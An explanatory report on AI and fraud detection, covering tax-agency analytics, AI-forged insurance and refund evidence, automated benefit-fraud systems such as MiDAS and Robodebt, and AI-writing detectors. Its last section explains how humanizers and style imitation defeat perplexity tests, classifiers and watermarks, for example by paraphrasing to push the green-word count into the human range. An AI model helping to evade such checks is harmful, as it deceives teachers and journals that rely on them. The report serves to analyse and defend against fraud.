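The IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to a GAO report. Actual growth was smaller, because at least 43 of the uses had started before August 2022 but the IRS didn't list them until 2023 or later. The agency was still developing 77 of the 126, and only about a third of the uses meant to improve efficiency or catch errors and fraud were in operation.

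GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency. The list also left out several tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. These gaps make it hard to tell how much fraud AI has stopped.

Staff may now be a bigger constraint than technology. During large staff cuts in 2025, the IRS's research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS still planned to use more AI, but it had not worked out which skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost. People have to update the models as fraud changes and deal with the cases the models select. In the inspection game, AI reduces fraud by making audits cheaper, but that helps less if an agency also cuts its audit staff.

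### What AI has added in the United Kingdom

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives a much larger figure. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) credits AI and advanced analytics with helping to protect and recover £10 billion in tax that year. HMRC uses these tools to find returns that may be inaccurate and to search large numbers of documents in complex cases, but trained staff make the final decisions.

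The £10 billion covers tax from any compliance work that AI or advanced analytics "directly enabled". It isn't an estimate of how much less HMRC would have collected without those tools. If a model picks out a company that an experienced inspector would have chosen anyway, all the tax from that case could still count. "Advanced analytics" can also include statistical methods much older than generative AI.

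HMRC's total compliance yield, the revenue it says would have been lost without its work, was £50.2 billion. The previous year's yield was £48.0 billion, according to the NAO, which audits the British government, so the increase was less than 5%. HMRC also hired more than 1,600 compliance officers in the year of the increase. AI may have helped, but the total doesn't show how much. It also includes estimates of how changes in the law and court victories affected other taxpayers' behavior.

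Figures for detected evasion can make AI look more useful than third-party reports. HMRC received data on more than 11 million foreign financial accounts in 2025–26, but since 2016–17 such data have directly brought in only £1.13 billion. We would expect this if reporting works mainly by deterrence, because many people declare their income when they know a foreign bank will report their account, which leaves HMRC less evasion to find. Similarly, audits in the Danish experiment found almost nothing to correct in the income that third parties reported, although enforcement worked best there.

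Since January 2026, British cryptocurrency companies have had to collect information on their customers' transactions and report it to HMRC. This should do more to prevent false claims about gains and losses than a model that looks for odd figures on a return, at least for people who use companies that report.

Criminals can avoid some of these checks by taking over someone else's tax account. HMRC saw a significant increase in attempts to take over newly registered value added tax (VAT) accounts before their owners could use them. It lost £46 million to fraudulent VAT repayments in 2025–26 and says it prevented another £921 million in losses. For income tax collected through payrolls, it lost an estimated £8 million and prevented about £150 million in losses. In both cases the losses were about 5% of what HMRC says criminals tried to take, although this would exclude any fraudulent repayments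 it mistook for genuine ones.

HMRC doesn't say whether the criminals used AI. It responded with stronger identity checks and a new center for preventing identity fraud. HMRC says no customer lost money, but some had to wait while it secured and reset their accounts.

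## Can insurers and shops still trust photos and documents?

A tax office can check a tax return against an employer's wage statement. Insurers and online shops seldom have a similar independent record, and they often pay small claims based on a photograph and an invoice that the claimant supplied. AI forgery does the most damage with these claims because they are too small to justify an inspection. For a large claim, an insurer can afford to send someone to compare the photograph with the car or house.

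### Why small claims depend on photographs

Someone with a small claim usually fills in a form and uploads evidence. Software checks the claim against the policy and a set of rules, such as a maximum amount. It then approves the claim or passes it to a person, who may ask for more evidence. Only a few claims reach an investigator or an engineer. Many other transactions work similarly. Debevoise points out that banks accept deposits from images of checks and employers reimburse expenses from pictures of receipts.

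This system worked because photographs were hard to fake and easy to check. In the inspection game, an engineer's visit that costs $150 and always reveals the truth is worthwhile only if the share of false claims is at least $150 divided by the claim amount. That share is 1.5% for $10,000 claims, 15% for $1,000 claims and 75% for $200 claims. An insurer would therefore pay $200 claims without a visit even if half of them were false.

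An insurer or shop could safely pay a $200 claim on a photo alone as long as a convincing fake took, say, $250 worth of a skilled person's time, since nobody would spend $250 to gain $200. An image generator removes that protection. More audits can keep free forgery in check when claims are $1,000 and audits cost $50, but they rarely make sense when claims are $200 and each audit requires a $150 visit. The main limit on fraud is then how many people are willing to lie. Deductibles spare insurers many of the smallest claims, but shops' refund policies usually have none.

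### What insurers have counted

Most published totals for 2025 and 2026 cover fraud of every kind. Aviva doesn't say how many AI-generated images it found, and the ABI's 2025 breakdown, as Actuarial Post reports it, has no category for them. The trade press also reports totals for two more British insurers, Zurich (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*) and Allianz UK (Recamara, 2026, *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud*).

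| Who counted | What they counted | Cases | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI, for British insurers | Fraudulent claims detected in 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |
| Aviva | Suspect claims in 2025 | 18,400 | £233 million | £12,700 |
| Zurich | Fraudulent claims over 12 months | 4,359 | £109.3 million | £25,100 |
| Allianz UK | Suspected fraud cases in 2025 | 34,200 | £174 million | £5,100 |

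Zurich's average is five times Allianz's, probably because they count different things. Allianz's total seems to include fraud in buying policies as well as in making claims. None of the four sells fraud detection as its main business, although insurers may hope that publicity will deter fraud.

Fraud totals also rose in the Netherlands and Poland, but either rise could have happened without AI. Dutch insurers detected more than 9,000 cases in 2024 and prevented €96 million in losses, according to NL Times' *Dutch insurers detect record 9,000 fraud cases, prevent €96 million in losses* (2025). The Polish Chamber of Insurance put actual and attempted fraud in Poland at nearly 800 million zloty in 2025, up 18%.

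The most suggestive British figures are for travel insurance, where claims are small and depend heavily on documents. Detected fraud cases rose 85% in 2025, to 4,500, but their total value rose only 16%, to £8.6 million, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. Easier forgery could explain this pattern, but so could insurers starting to check small travel claims more carefully.

Some accounts attribute far more fraud to AI than anyone has measured. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026) attributes all of Aviva's £233 million to AI. It also calls that sum financial losses, although it is the value of the claims that Aviva detected. The same OECD incident database also attributed all of Norway's false deductions to AI.

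In a survey by Verisk (2026), which sells fraud detection, one in three consumers said they would consider digitally altering a claim image or document to strengthen their case. In the full study, 55% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers said they were at least somewhat likely to make "a small, rule-bending edit". That could mean anything from brightening a dark photograph to making a dent look deeper. Respondents may also not have answered honestly, and those who said they would make an edit might not do it.

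### What a fake refund claim costs the merchant

Online refunds are often smaller still. Chinese marketplaces sometimes refund buyers without asking for the goods back, as do all 14 platforms that Zhang and colleagues compared, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart. The researchers interviewed 29 people about how buyers exploit this in China. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, including one who had worked for both. The interviews averaged 48 minutes and covered particular disputes, how people had judged the evidence, and what had stopped them from contesting it.

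Participants described fabricated images of moldy durians, cracked shoes and snapped phone cases. One platform worker said refund requests of up to 20 yuan, or about $3, are basically approved automatically, and another said the system paid after receiving just two pictures. A merchant compared the fraud to a bet that costs nothing to lose, because a buyer whose claim fails still keeps the item.

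Of the 17 participants on the merchant side, 12 said that gathering evidence to disprove a claim took merchants disproportionately more effort than requesting a refund took buyers. A fruit seller who makes about one yuan per order said a one-sentence complaint could trigger a refund. Another merchant films every shipment because the platform rejects a buyer's claim only when the evidence against it is very strong. Many merchants also pay to avoid bad reviews, because a bad review can cost them more than the goods.

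Suppose contesting a 20-yuan refund takes a merchant half an hour of work at 24 yuan an hour, and half of appeals succeed. An appeal then costs 12 yuan and recovers 10 on average, so the merchant loses money by appealing even when it knows the picture is fake. A perfect detector would not help this merchant unless the platform accepted the result as proof.

The interviews explain why merchants give in, but they can't show how common AI refund fraud is. Merchants can't report the fakes that fooled them, and they have an interest in describing the rules as unfair. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's costs or interview any attackers.

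### Looking for traces of AI

The simplest defense is to look closely at the picture. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that they look for damage that makes no physical sense, such as a plastic phone case snapped neatly down the middle or eggshell cracks with very regular edges. This works only while generators make such mistakes and people notice them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Lu and colleagues in which people recognized AI images with 61% accuracy, not far above guessing, and generators have improved since.

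Detection software hasn't clearly solved the problem. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es et al., 2025), a report on motor insurance from the consulting firm Milliman, found that off-the-shelf tools give mixed results and that advanced forensic tools often struggle. Many online tools also require the insurer to upload sensitive customer data. One Chinese merchant's tool relied mainly on watermarks, so it detected nothing once someone had removed them.

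Some reported accuracy figures are higher, but they may not apply to claims. Zhang and colleagues cite 91.78% for a method that Gu and colleagues built in 2021 to detect deepfakes by looking for inconsistencies across a video. A photograph of a bumper contains much less information for the method to check.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the two error rates that matter most to an insurer. These are how often the detector misses fakes from generators released after its training, and how often it flags honest photographs that people have edited in ordinary ways, such as by fixing the lighting or sharpening a blurry picture.

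The second rate could be very high even for a good detector. In a hypothetical million claims, 1% contain a faked picture, and 10% of the honest claimants have touched up their photographs with an AI tool. A detector that finds 90% of AI-altered pictures and never flags an untouched one would flag 9,000 frauds and 89,100 honest claims. All the flagged pictures would have been altered with AI, but only about 9% of the flagged claims would be fraudulent. The detector would also miss a fraudulent claim that used an unaltered photograph of somebody else's damaged car.

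It is cheaper to check metadata, the information a phone stores with a photo, which can include the time and the device. Gaweda and colleagues warn that attackers can easily get around such checks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of a cryptographic link between a photo and its metadata. Compression can also damage metadata, so missing details are poor evidence of fraud.

Insurers can still catch careless attackers. The *CBV Factsheet* (2025) from the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars, describes a customer who claimed €500 for a broken television soon after buying a policy. A clock in the photographs showed a date before the policy began, so the insurer refused the claim and canceled the policy. Today the customer could use an AI tool to change the date on the clock.

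### Why pooled data catches repeat attackers

Insurers and shops can also search for earlier uses of a picture, which works whether or not AI made it. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues about someone who used one manipulated photograph to claim compensation from four shops at once. Some merchants already look for matches by posting suspicious pictures in group chats.

Even if an attacker generates a new image for every claim, other details may match, such as a delivery address that several accounts share. The advantage of pooling grows with the number of claims. If each new false claim has a 30% chance of matching one of the attacker's earlier ones, someone who files one claim can't be exposed this way, someone who files two has a 30% chance of exposure, and someone who files ten has a 96% chance.

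This is a serious gap, because much insurance fraud involves adding something to a real loss. Exaggeration was the most common kind of fraud in the ABI's 2025 figures, accounting for 26,900 of the 93,900 cases. Some of those people may have done it before. But a driver who adds an old scratch to one genuine claim is using a real name, car and accident, and a database of other people's claims contains nothing suspicious about them.

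Shared records might deter this driver in another way. British insurers check an Insurance Fraud Register when someone applies for cover, according to Which?'s *Insurance fraud tops £1bn*. Being on the register could cost someone who will need car insurance for decades far more than the scratch is worth, though the insurer still has to discover the exaggeration by other means.

It also makes a false accusation more harmful, because other insurers will see the entry. The Verbond van Verzekeraars reports the outcomes of 12 complaints about entries in the Dutch register. Four led to removal, one led to a shorter listing, and seven changed nothing. These outcomes suggest that insurers list some people who shouldn't be there, but we can't estimate an error rate from them because people who complain aren't a random sample of those on the register.

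Privacy law limits how much companies can share, and 10 of the 29 participants in the Chinese study saw it as an obstacle to a common database. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms exchange digital fingerprints of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. Two shops could then find out that they had received the same picture without exposing the buyer's details. Australian insurers are also organizing a joint response to AI-made claims and say their defenses haven't kept pace, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

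### Asking for live video or the object itself

A fake photograph is less useful to an attacker if the checker can ask for more evidence. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that people with fabricated evidence usually can't produce extra pictures and videos. However, a merchant who asked buyers to film themselves opening parcels found that most declined, and refusing is only weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 3% of refund requests are fake, and 90% of attackers and 40% of honest buyers refuse to send a video. The honest buyers may, for example, have already thrown away the rotten fruit they want refunded. Then only about 6.5% of those who refuse are attackers.

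An insurer can go further and accept only pictures taken live in its own app, which leaves less opportunity to edit them. Attackers can respond by hijacking the phone's camera or feeding the app a video they prepared earlier. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of just 60% for one way of verifying video, but this is weak evidence about how well an app would verify a dent, because Tursman and colleagues designed that method in 2020 to check the geometry of faces. Live capture also doesn't prevent claims for real damage that the claimant caused. Merchants in the study described buyers who had ripped clothes or broken mirrors themselves.

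A shop can defeat a fabricated photo by getting the item back and inspecting it, and sometimes just offering a return is enough. One merchant said that buyers making false claims refuse returns and exchanges because they want money. But returning and inspecting a cheap item can cost more than the item is worth, and moldy fruit isn't worth sending back.

Attackers have also learned to cheat on returns. Some send back a counterfeit, and others mail the real item and then have the carrier redirect it back to themselves. Both tricks work better because platforms often refund the buyer before the merchant has opened the parcel, and merchants said it was very hard to recover money from a closed case. Refunding only after inspection would stop much of this but would make honest buyers wait. Sellers can also put a unique code or random pattern on each product, which makes it harder to return a different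 item in its place.

An insurer can send an engineer to confirm that a dent exists, but the visit won't always show when it happened or what else the accident cost. Aviva says that motor fraud is shifting from staged collisions toward exaggerated claims for repairs, hire cars and injuries. The value of the motor fraud it detected, excluding the Direct Line brands, rose 39% in 2025. Much of the evidence for these costs is paperwork, which the insurer can check by asking the garage or clinic. That works against a claimant who forges an invoice alone, but not if the garage or clinic is involved in the fraud. Aviva also reports a growing number of property claims in which a few dishonest loss assessors, whom customers hire to handle their claims, have inflated repair costs.

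## What has automated checking done to fraud and to honest claimants in public benefits?

False positives do more harm in public benefits than in most of the other contests. A wrongly delayed benefit payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas a wrongly delayed insurance claim for a dented bumper inconveniences a driver. People on benefits usually need the money soon, often can't afford a lawyer and have no competing agency to turn to. The law also entitles them to payment if they qualify, so an agency can't deal with fraud by refusing a whole class of small claims.

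Wrong payments also have different causes. Organized groups claim in other people's names, real claimants hide earnings or savings, and claimants and officials both make honest mistakes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates fraud and error by checking random samples of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives these estimates for 2025–26.

| | Value |
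|---|---|
| Overpaid because of suspected fraud | £6.8 billion |
| Overpaid because of claimants' mistakes | £2.0 billion |
| Overpaid because of officials' mistakes | £1.1 billion |
| Underpaid because of officials' mistakes | £1.2 billion |
| Unpaid because of claimants' mistakes | £3.7 billion |

Separating fraud from error is partly a matter of judgment, because DWP counts an overpayment as fraud when it suspects intent. The National Audit Office also objects that DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring other benefits, even though its own records show that it pays them those benefits. A system that looks only for overpayments does not help the people missing the £4.9 billion in the last two rows of the table.

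Fraud fell from 3.0% of UK benefit spending in 2021–22 to 2.2%, according to a DWP answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). These estimates come from random samples, not counts of detected cases. They show no surge in fraud as generative AI spread, although reviewers could have missed some good forgeries.

### Mass fraud before capable AI

The largest recent wave of benefit fraud began in the United States in 2020, when states had to pay unemployment benefits quickly to huge numbers of people. One temporary program, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered self-employed people and others outside the regular system. These applicants often had no employer to confirm that they had lost work, and for most of 2020 they could certify their own eligibility without proof of past work. Thieves filed claims with stolen names and Social Security numbers, sometimes in several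 states at once.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits. GAO sampled payments and compared them with other federal records. The Labor Department thought the result was probably too high, and its inspector general had earlier put the figure at $76 billion. AEI, a Washington think tank, says much of the difference arose because GAO included Pandemic Unemployment Assistance.

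By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's estimate. GAO told Congress that federal investigations had led to just over 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023.

Most of this fraud happened before ChatGPT's release. The thieves needed personal details and a form that asked for little else, so better writing from AI would hardly have helped them. AI matters more for the identity checks that agencies have added since. The Labor Department allocated about $1.4 billion in grants for purposes that included fighting fraud, and some states bought verification software.

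Identity-checking software typically compares a photograph of an identity document with a live picture of the applicant. A deepfake, an AI-made image or video of a person, could let a thief pass this check under a stolen name. A synthetic identity, which mixes real details with invented ones, may leave no victim to notice and complain. The danger is greatest in programs that, like Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), have no employer's report to check a claim against. Stricter face checks could also shut out honest people who lack a suitable phone or a current identity document.

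### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. When a claimant's account differed from an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant questions, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't reply, MiDAS treated the case as fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked these decisions and that the system had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan.

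The best-known error rate for MiDAS is 92%, which Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) takes from a state audit that found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That rate could exaggerate the problem, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged an error rate of 93% for all findings that no human had reviewed.

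By then Michigan had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. It was still reviewing about 28,000 others, most of which seem to have involved staff. It reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed in early 2017, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the rest, about two-thirds of all the findings were wrong. Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, but fraud findings that are wrong nearly half the time are still very unreliable.

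MiDAS applied crude rules, rather than a misleading pattern learned by a statistical model. It also made claimants prove their innocence and left out human review. The auditor also found that the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so many of them couldn't appeal in time. Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the accusations and the property it had seized (State of Michigan, 2022).

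### Australia's averaging rule

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also used a simple rule. Australia's welfare agency compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the agency spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when the student earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though the student owes nothing. A 10% penalty raises the false debt to A$2,860.

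The employer's report in this example is accurate. Third-party reports work well for tax because tax depends on the year's income, but Australian benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so even an accurate annual total couldn't settle a claim.

For years, the agency had compared these records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review. Staff contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Letters left out the compliance division's phone number to push people online.

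By late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as staff had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the agency could have expected to decide most cases by averaging. By January 2017, it had produced debts for 76% of the people who had gone through the online system.

The expansion's planners also overestimated how much fraud and error was left to find. Staff had already been reviewing the files with the largest discrepancies, and those reviews had probably yielded most of the money. Cheap automation let the agency pursue hundreds of thousands of weaker cases, where a discrepancy was less likely to mean a substantial debt.

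The Australian government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment approving the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judgment also records that people died in circumstances connected to these debts.

The New Daily (2026) reports that Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total appears to include all the refunded or canceled debts, which the government was never entitled to collect. The two court settlements account for up to A$660 million, excluding the cost of running the scheme. The government had expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first three years of records.

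Appeals corrected some individual debts but didn't end the use of averaging. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the method, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and the agency fixed those cases and kept averaging in others. Better software wouldn't have solved that problem, nor would it have stopped officials from misleading others. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and another had misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme.

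### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often many thousands of euros per family. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A statistical model played a part here. From 2013 the authority used one to score applications for the risk of error, and for years its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The highest-scoring applications were sent to staff for review.

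Much of the damage came after the model had selected a family. The authority interpreted the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove they had paid their €200 share of the childcare costs might have to repay all of it. Staff demanded extensive documents and often treated gaps in them as signs of fraud. A fairer model would have changed which families faced these demands, but those families would still have faced ruin over small mistakes.

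### A British model that only refers cases

DWP's machine learning model is much milder. It screens requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or refuses each one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that referred requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample. Honest applicants whose requests were referred typically waited one extra day.

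Even so, most of the people the model refers are probably honest. Fraud and error made up between 0% and 7.5% of the value of advances in 2024–25. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar, at most about 22% of the requests the model referred were fraudulent.

The savings have been small too. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reports that the model led staff to reject about 7,000 requests over three years and directly saved less than £5 million. If its precision was 22%, the model would also have referred about 25,000 honest people, and more if its precision was lower. DWP didn't tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that all of DWP's counter-fraud work saved an estimated £4.5 billion from April 2022 to March 2025, so the model's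 share was around 0.1%. DWP says its other controls prevented far more fraud in advances.

DWP also measured whether the model treated groups differently. In this table, 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
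| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest sign of a fault is that the model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often and was right less often. Referrals of foreign nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, which suggests that the model applied a similar standard to both groups. But an honest foreign national was more than twice as likely to be referred. A referral counted as correct if an employee refused the request, so these figures would hide any bias that employees shared with the model.

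Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't prevent such gaps, because other details of a request may still differ between groups. The IMA (2026), which monitors citizens' rights in the UK, says confidential information from DWP satisfied it that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. DWP couldn't test for bias by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. It has promised to retrain the model.

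Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model. The city designed its Smart Check system to choose which welfare applications to investigate without using nationality or gender. In tests, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, so the developers reweighted the training data. When the city tried the revised model on real applications in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

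### Does a human decision protect honest people?

DWP defends its model by saying that a person always makes the decision. It makes the same promise about a newer model it is testing to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The Dutch tax authority also had people review its model's selections, so the promise isn't enough by itself.

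DWP's design for advances has better protection. It mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen requests and doesn't tell employees which is which or show them a risk score, so they can't simply defer to the model. If the estimate of the model's precision is about right, employees approve most of the requests it refers, which also suggests that they don't automatically treat those requests as fraudulent.

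Whether claimants are paid during a review matters just as much. Michigan's unemployment agency, already notorious for the false accusations made by its MiDAS system, paid out at least $3.9 billion improperly during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reports. In December 2022 it still had about 800,000 fraud investigations open and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but for honest claimants who were left unpaid, an open investigation had the same effect as a refusal.

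A model that only refers cases for review can help honest claimants if it replaces a less accurate selection method. About 20% of the Universal Credit claims that DWP reviewed were incorrect, so it reviewed 80 correct claims for every 20 incorrect ones it found. If a model raised the share to 40%, DWP could find the same 20 while reviewing only 30 correct claims. If DWP kept doing 100 reviews instead, it would find 40 incorrect claims but still review 60 correct ones, so honest claimants would benefit less.

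### Who gains when claimants do the checking

Automated debt collection works best against people who are easy to find. US states recovered about 1% of what GAO estimates pandemic fraudsters took, while Australia collected about 43% of the Robodebts it had no right to claim. The fraudsters had used other people's names and could disappear with the money. The Australian government knew who its recipients were and could take money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

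An agency can also look successful because of its mistakes. Suppose it sends 1,000 debt letters for A$2,000 each, and only 50 of the recipients owe the money. Of the 950 who don't, 380 spend ten hours each proving that they owe nothing, and 570 don't reply. If the agency collects from the 50 debtors and the 570 who didn't reply, it recovers A$1.24 million, of which only A$100,000 was owed. Its accounts show a large saving and leave out the 3,800 hours of unpaid work.

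The break-even rule for audits in the inspection game leaves out costs to the claimant. If the agency in this example had to refund the false debts and pay each of the 950 honest people A$200 for their trouble, it would lose A$90,000 even if the letters were free. It would then have a reason to check the weaker cases itself before sending letters, or to drop them.

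## Can schools and journals still tell who did the work?

Like the Australians who received Robodebt letters, students suspected of using AI can be flagged by a computer and then have to show that they did nothing wrong. Schools also face a difficulty that benefit agencies don't, because an essay can be accurate in every sentence and still break the rules if the student had help. The school wants to know what the student can do alone.

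AI detectors can indicate whether a student used AI, but not whether the student broke a rule. Turnitin, a company whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, found some AI in 53.6% of the Australian submissions it scanned from October 2025 to April 2026 (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). That figure doesn't measure cheating, because some courses allow AI and others allow it only for polishing.

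An experiment in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily detectors confuse text that AI edited with text that AI wrote. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either improve the prose of abstracts from papers published from 2013 to 2015 or write new abstracts from the articles. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and 97% of the new ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 84%. A detector could therefore easily flag a student who did all the thinking and used an LLM only to improve the wording, along with one who did none of the thinking.

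Lighter edits seem less likely to be flagged. The organizers of a track for opinion papers at NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference, had an LLM proofread or lightly edit passages from ten papers that predate ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of them. Karr and colleagues had asked for prose that sounded more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar.

### How detectors work and how humanizers get past them

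Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through an LLM, note the probability p that the LLM gave to each word, and calculate

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10, and less likely words raise it. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine wrote the text. GPTZero uses perplexity and how much it varies through the text, according to the research organization Epoch AI. But people who write with a small vocabulary are also predictable, so their writing can have low perplexity too.

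Other detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram's developers also look for human passages that the classifier mislabels as AI and train it further on those, which lowers the false positive rate. A classifier can detect patterns that perplexity doesn't capture, but it may do badly on kinds of writing that were rare in its training data.

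A detector can find a watermark by counting the words that the LLM developer's secret rule favors. Suppose the rule marks half of all words as "green" at each point in a text. In 300 words, a person would use about 150 green words, give or take 9. If the LLM uses 225, the excess is almost certainly not due to chance. If a paraphrase brings the count down to 156, it falls within the normal range for a person's writing.

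Humanizers are tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. They can defeat a perplexity test by choosing less likely words, and a watermark by replacing enough of the green words. To defeat a classifier, they have to remove whatever patterns it learned, which is harder if its developers trained it on humanized text. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), who all work for Pangram, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE*. They found that many detectors failed on the tools' output, but one trained on humanized text remained accurate.

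Pangram says some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated.

Humanizing can also damage a text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) warns that a rewrite can change a number or drop a name while barely changing the overall meaning. In one published example, the humanizer StealthGPT added a 2017 recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" to a bland remark about respectful language. A teacher who checks facts might catch that addition even if the detector doesn't flag the text.

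### How accurate detectors are

AI detectors did poorly in early tests. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a study by Liang and colleagues (2023) in which seven detectors labeled over 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written but made almost no mistakes on native speakers' essays.

Teachers without AI detectors did badly at spotting AI-written exam answers. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, missed 94% of the AI submissions. On average, they also gave these submissions higher grades than those of real students.

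Commercial detectors have since improved greatly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) paired 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 with matching ones written by four LLMs. It tested detectors on these passages, then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT and tested them again. The ranges below cover different genres and LLMs.

| Length | Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | Missed after StealthGPT |
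|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 700–1,000 words | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% | 26–77% |
| About 200–460 words | Pangram | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0–3.7% |
| | GPTZero | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 35–59% |
| About 80–130 words | Pangram | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.0–5.0% |
| | GPTZero | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% | 56–68% |

The first two columns of results slightly overstate both detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested. With a single threshold of 0.5 throughout, Pangram still flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the AI ones. But flagging none of 1,992 human passages is consistent with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human writing, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%.

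Epoch AI ran a similar test on the detector versions available in June 2026, using newer LLMs. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%, including 10% of the fiction. All three caught nearly everything the LLMs wrote from a simple prompt. When the LLMs first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10–18% of the passages overall and 24–29% of the scientific writing. A student could do the same with old essays, without needing a humanizer.

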